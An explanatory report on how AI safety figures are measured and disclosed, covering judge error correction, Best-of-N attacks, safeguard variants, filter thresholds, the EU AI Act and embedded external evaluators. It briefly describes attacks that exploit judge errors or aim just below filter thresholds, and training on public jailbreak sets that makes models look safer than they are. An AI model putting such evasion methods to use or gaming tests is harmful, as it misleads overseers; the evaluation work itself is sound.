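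Judges' errors get worse on answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) uses 6,642 human labels, collected using five attack methods on four open models. Judges performed only slightly better than chance. However, an earlier judge had flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left mostly difficult cases. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. The near-chance result therefore applies to disputed answers and would be far too pessimistic for a whole test run.

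Schwinn and colleagues also found that some attacks do well largely by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the most harmful-looking answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, independently each time. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 2% of requests if a developer allows one try at each, and on about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) if an outsider allows 100.

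### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people label a sample of answers, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the overall figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways an answer can get flagged. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of safe answers it passes). The observed failure rate $p$ is then

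$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

The first term is the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of a model's answers. The corrected failure rate is

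$$\theta = \frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.88} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Out of 10,000 answers, about 114 are unsafe, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,886 safe answers, so roughly two thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. When unsafe answers are rare, even a small error rate on safe answers can produce more false alarms than real failures.

The correction is fragile for the same reason. With a specificity of 97%, the corrected rate would be zero, and with 99% it would be 2.2%. A sample of 1,000 human-labeled safe answers would give a specificity of 98% a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%, before counting uncertainty in the other two numbers. A developer that reports a failure rate below 1% with an automated judge needs either a very accurate judge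 or people to check the flagged answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same error rates to every model can create a false difference between models. In a hypothetical case, two models both have a true failure rate of 1.1%, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the first model's answers and 96% on the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses dangers at length before refusing. The judge flags 3.0% of the first model's answers and 5.0% of the second's. If the tester corrects both figures with the first model's error rates, the second model appears to fail 3.4% of the time, three times as often as the first. The tester should therefore have people label answers from each model separately, especially when the judge and one of the models come from the same developer.

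### The same model with different safeguards

SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the variants as the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards. One text-based test measured whether the model would help with a hazardous biological task.

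| Variant | Requests refused, % |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0 |
| System-level classifiers off, first version | 2.1 |
| System-level classifiers off, updated version | 100 |
| Production safeguards, three configurations | 100 |

The 2.1% was a surprise because the earlier models SecureBio had tested with the classifiers off had refused every request. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied the updated version. The production configurations had blocked every request throughout, so an outsider testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The problem still mattered because attackers can sometimes get around classifiers and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

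The 2.1% refusal rate doesn't distinguish among the other 97.9% of answers. In some of them, the model replaced the hazardous material with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio points out that a user could still apply such help to dangerous material. A judge who counts harmless answers as safe might have accepted some of these, but none of them count towards a refusal rate. Readers can therefore misjudge a model if they compare one organisation's refusal rate with another's safe rate.

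In image tests, a developer's safety figure can be lower or higher than an outsider's, depending on whether each tested the model alone or with a filter. Suppose a VLM answers 20% of harmful image requests unsafely, and a filter blocks nine in ten of those answers. If the developer reports a safe rate of 80% for the model alone, a customer testing the product with the filter will measure 98%. If the developer instead reports 98%, someone who runs the model through a service without the filter will find a failure rate of 20% rather than 2%.

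Some protection doesn't appear in either the developer's figure or the outsider's. OpenAI says it counters cyber misuse with trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Offline detection may stop a criminal days later without changing any answer a tester records. It can also interrupt the test. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended. An interrupted run may cover only the easier or earlier part of a test set.

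Testers also have to decide how to count requests that get no answer. If a filter blocks 200 of 400 requests and 20 of the remaining answers are unsafe, the failure rate is 5% if the tester counts blocked requests as safe and 10% if the tester leaves them out. Some of Ma and colleagues' percentages suggest missing answers. They report a safe rate of 95.06% for Gemini 3 Pro on SIUO, which has 167 prompts. No whole number of safe answers out of 167 gives that percentage, but 154 out of 162 does. The effect is tiny here, but it could be large for a product with an active filter.

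### Changes between one test and the next

A figure can also go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing. Schwinn and colleagues give frequent unannounced updates as another reason for excluding closed models. Results can change quickly. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. If it had stopped at the preliminary findings, it would have published a refusal rate of 2.1% for a variant that OpenAI replaced before release. SecureBio knew about the change because OpenAI supplied the new variant directly, whereas an ordinary customer might see only that an attack had stopped working.

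The older, publicly announced change from GPT-4V to GPT-4o shows why a tester can't assume that a new version is safer in every respect. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o resisted text jailbreaks better than GPT-4V in almost every comparison, but was less safe when given plain harmful text without any attack. In the physical harm category, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.7% to 24.3%.

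The judges' scores above indicate that the newer model, GPT-4o, was also less safe than GPT-4V on images. According to the GPT-4o judge, moving the SafeBench requests into images lowered GPT-4V's average failure rate from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised GPT-4o's from 16.2% to 24.0%. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be more vulnerable because it integrates images and text better. A developer that tested only text jailbreaks would have reported that safety had improved, while an outsider that tested only images would have reported that it had declined.

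To check whether a closed model has changed, a tester can rerun a small fixed set of requests at the beginning and end of every evaluation. The set should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since an update that makes the model refuse everything would otherwise look like an improvement. The tester also has to use the same judge each time or rescore the old answers with the new judge.

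### Uncertainty from the number of trials

Small samples can make two compatible results look contradictory. If a developer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%. An outsider who finds three failures in 300 similar trials hasn't contradicted that result. If the two failure rates were identical, all three failures would fall in one of the two runs about a quarter of the time. For any reasonably large sample with no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

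The trials also have to be independent, and in image tests they often aren't. MM-SafetyBench has three images for each question, so its 5,040 prompts provide less information than 5,040 unrelated requests would. If a model always responds the same way to all three versions, 300 prompts amount to 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 1% to about 3%.

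*The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses earlier work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that randomness in the models' answers and trivial changes in procedure caused surprising variation in safety scores. Running the same test set several times shows how much the score fluctuates, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of requests.

Two models can also have the same single-attempt failure rate but differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose single attempts succeed 1% of the time against each model. Against the first, every request has a 1% chance of success on each try. Against the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 independent attempts per request, an attacker has succeeded on about 63% of requests against the first model and 1% against the second. *The Great Pretender* cites an argument by Feng and colleagues that success over many attempts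 is the more faithful measure of practical risk. It also cites their method for predicting this measure from fewer trials, which uses a statistical distribution of success probabilities instead of assuming one probability for all requests.

### What a card must state

There is some agreement on what developers and evaluators should report. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends shared benchmarks, false-positive rates on harmless requests, standard measures of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards, and separate results for each major deployment configuration. SecureBio discloses which configurations it could access for each evaluation. Both deal with biological misuse, but the same information is necessary for images. For an image-safety figure to be comparable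 with anyone else's, a card has to state:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, the thinking mode and any system prompt;
- which filters and monitors were active, and how the developer counted blocked or missing answers;
- the source and number of distinct requests, their languages and categories, and how many image versions and repeated runs each one had;
- whether the harm was in typed text, in writing inside the image, in the scene itself or only in the combination;
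- whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the model, how many attempts they had, and whether the model had trained against them;
- the judge's name, version and threshold, whether it saw the image, and its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled answers from this model;
- the number of failures in each category, the weights in any average, a confidence interval, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

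The raw counts are especially useful because readers can recalculate an average with their own weights, as with Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro. But readers can't rescore the answers with a different judge unless they have the original answers. A developer that plans to compare future models with this one should therefore keep every answer, along with the image and request that produced it, and rescore all of them whenever it changes the judge.

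## How much documentation should be public

A developer that records everything a safety figure depends on must still decide who can read it. It can publish the details, show them only to regulators or chosen testers, or keep them private. Supporters of wide publication argue that outsiders could use the details to make discoveries, while developers who withhold them cite the risk of helping attackers and competitors.

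### The case for publishing

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, asks evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can "form their own views" without trusting someone else's judgment. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the reasons apply to image safety too. Competitors learn from each other mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies have different incentives from employees, since they gain much less from moving fast. Published evidence also makes it easier to spot evaluators who did a poor or overly friendly job.

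The comparison of Qwen3-VL with Gemini 3 Pro is a small example of what published details let readers check. Ma and colleagues published a result and a prompt count for each test set, and without these a reader could not discover that Qwen3-VL's lead comes from the smallest set. OpenAI's description of its image test doesn't state the number of requests or identify the judge, so nobody outside the company can check GPT-6 Astra's result in the same way.

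OpenAI is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies tend to publish evaluation results in too little detail for others to reproduce, and that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by the same researchers, calls sharing the information that companies hold "an essential public good".

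### The case for holding back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information: "Some of it could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". OpenAI also cited safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's size and architecture. Each reason needs its own evidence.

Cryptographers' standard reply to the claim about malicious actors is Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The analogy with AI models is limited because the owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key quickly, while a developer that learns of a way around a model's refusals may have to retrain the model. Even then, anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps the old version.

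Outsiders can hardly assess the commercial claim, because they would need to see the secrets to know their value. IBM is a partial counterexample to the claim. Stanford HAI reports that IBM alone among the 13 companies gives enough detail for others to replicate its training data, and that it lets outsiders such as auditors access the data. But companies that sell mainly to businesses were generally more transparent in the index, so IBM's choice is weak evidence of how much the same disclosure would harm OpenAI or Google. The index's researchers consider the downsides of transparency an open question.

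### Who gains from which detail

Both sides tend to argue about "documentation" as a whole, but its contents differ a lot in what they are worth to an attacker.

The name of the vision encoder is the only detail that experiments have addressed. Attackers have fooled commercial models without knowing it, and sharing an encoder wasn't enough to make jailbreak images transfer, so withholding the name protects little. The same results imply that publishing it helps testers less than they might hope. The main reason left for withholding it is commercial, and the Qwen and Kimi teams, who published the name, evidently didn't find that reason compelling.

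Summaries of training data help testers choose languages and document types, and they help attackers in the same way. The risk depends on how detailed the summary is. An attacker could use a list of the exact websites a developer crawls to plant material for the next model to learn from, but could not do this with a count of scanned documents by language. The studies described so far did not measure how much either kind of summary helps an attacker, so they don't provide evidence for this argument.

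A description of safety tuning is probably the most useful of these details to testers, and therefore the most awkward to publish. If a developer discloses that its tuning data had few examples of harm shown only in a picture, attackers also learn where the model is likely to be weak. But they could find that weakness anyway by sending a few hundred requests, so secrecy would mainly delay attacks. None of the studies described so far compared attackers with and without such a description. Publishing also has a concrete benefit, since the release of VLGuard by Zong and colleagues let others try it on newer models and discover how much it can increase needless refusals.

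Publishing the evaluation protocol (the judge, the counts, the settings and the treatment of blocked requests) seems to give attackers almost no help. The evidence that disclosure benefits outsiders is also strongest here, since the earlier recalculations depended on these details. The test questions are an exception. Training on the public set JailBreakV made a model look much safer against a familiar attack but no safer against adaptive ones, which is a good reason to publish the method and keep some questions private.

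Filter thresholds are the clearest case for secrecy. A threshold is the score at which a filter blocks something, and someone who knows it can aim just below it. Malik and colleagues found that randomly changing images protected ordinary models from an attacker who didn't know how the images would change, which is at least indirect support for keeping such settings private. Testers seldom need the threshold itself if they have the error rates it produces. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows how a developer can report these. It defines one detection rate for the filter on generated images, another for the filter on prompts, and a third for what the prompt filter adds:

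$$\text{combined rate} = \text{image-filter rate} + \text{share caught only by the prompt filter}$$

An image filter might catch 90% of violating images and a prompt filter 60%, but with so much overlap that the two together catch only 94%. Publishing these rates would show readers that the prompt filter adds little, without revealing either filter's settings to attackers.

### A child-safety classifier with published error rates

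In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image might be child sexual abuse material, and published a model card with performance figures. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this can't identify new ones. To find those, they have relied on only a few classifiers, whose makers published almost nothing about how well they work.

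In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card. The card covers the classifier's architecture, intended use, categories, data and limitations, with substantial detail on recall (the share of abuse images that the classifier flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that are abuse). OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material.

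These figures matter because a classifier that works very well in one setting can produce too many false flags in another. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has 85% recall and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a queue of 10,000 reported images, 1,000 of them abusive, it flags 850 abusive images and 9 harmless ones. On a platform with 10 million uploads, 100 of them abusive, it flags 85 abusive images and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Without the error rates, an organisation can't tell how many human reviewers it will need.

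OpenAI also broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images in one racial group and between 84.5% and 90.3% in the others. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that, if the test images are representative, abuse of some children is more likely to go unnoticed. They credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They can't say whether rivals' classifiers do better, because the rivals publish no cards.

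The first company to publish an embarrassing figure looks worse than competitors that publish none, which deters companies from disclosing. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and even liability as a major obstacle to disclosure inside companies. They respond that hiding risks "doesn’t make them go away", and cite research from other areas of image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias. That research is probably the best available evidence that publishing a bad number can improve a system, though it comes from different products.

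Published error rates give offenders some information about where detection is weaker. Open access to the classifier would create a different risk, because anyone could submit images and watch the scores. OpenAI limits this risk by offering the classifier free of charge, but only to vetted organisations, according to its notice in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. Access to its general moderation model for text and images is less restricted. The model is free for developers within a rate limit and returns a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). So a company can publish how well a safeguard works and still restrict who may probe it.

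### What the EU requires, and for whom

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to disclose different amounts of information to different readers. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

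| Information | AI Office | Downstream firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Design choices and training methods | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Training data | Types, origin, selection and filtering | Types, origin and filtering, where applicable | Summary on an official form |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No duty | No duty |
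| Evaluation results, adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | For models with systemic risk | No duty | No duty |

Developers must keep documentation up to date for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they hand it over only on request, and officials must keep it confidential. Firms that build products on someone else's model get enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, subject to trade secret protection. Developers must also publish a training summary, like the one OpenAI filled in for GPT-6 Astra, but can choose whether to publish their copyright policy.

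The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Below that level, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to the AI Office and downstream firms if they publish the weights and information on architecture and use. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that training Kimi K2.5 took about $10^{25}$ operations, so it isn't clear whether the model is above or below the threshold.

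Many large developers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. According to the transparency index, signatories score slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclose more about matters such as usage policies.

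The public summary seems to have produced new information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero points for its account of how it acquired training data for o3 and o4-mini, which was a general sentence about public, third-party and user-provided information. OpenAI's entries for Astra on the EU form are noticeably more specific. But the Act doesn't give independent testers of image safety any information about refusals or the evaluation of harmful pictures. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and those experts may see more than the public does.

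### Testers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to choose such experts themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

The redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercial, but someone worried about a race between AI companies could also defend it on safety grounds. METR was allowed to disclose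 that its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. Redaction can do less damage than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

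Private access revealed information that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had obscured. The public version put AI's acceleration of the company's research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a possibility that readers of the public report alone had little chance of noticing.

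OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and controls the rest of its report, but it may not publish results on internal-only models. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

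Transluce itself does not consider this the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes two critics. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, a safety employee OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

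Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September for giving external evaluators the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise during development. Two months later, Apollo accepted less access than that. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also from Apollo, describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because a clean report means less from evaluators who saw a tenth of the relevant material than from evaluators who saw most of it.

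The timing of publication is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a working attack, and software companies have long asked the same of people who find security holes. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a published safety figure is misleading, because customers continue to rely on that figure in the meantime.

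The topics that Transluce and Apollo Research list concern deception, reward hacking and models that subvert oversight, and don't include harmful images. An assessor with similar access could still count how many of a model's safety examples contained harm only in the picture, a number the public reports don't give. The assessor could publish that count without releasing any examples or filter settings.
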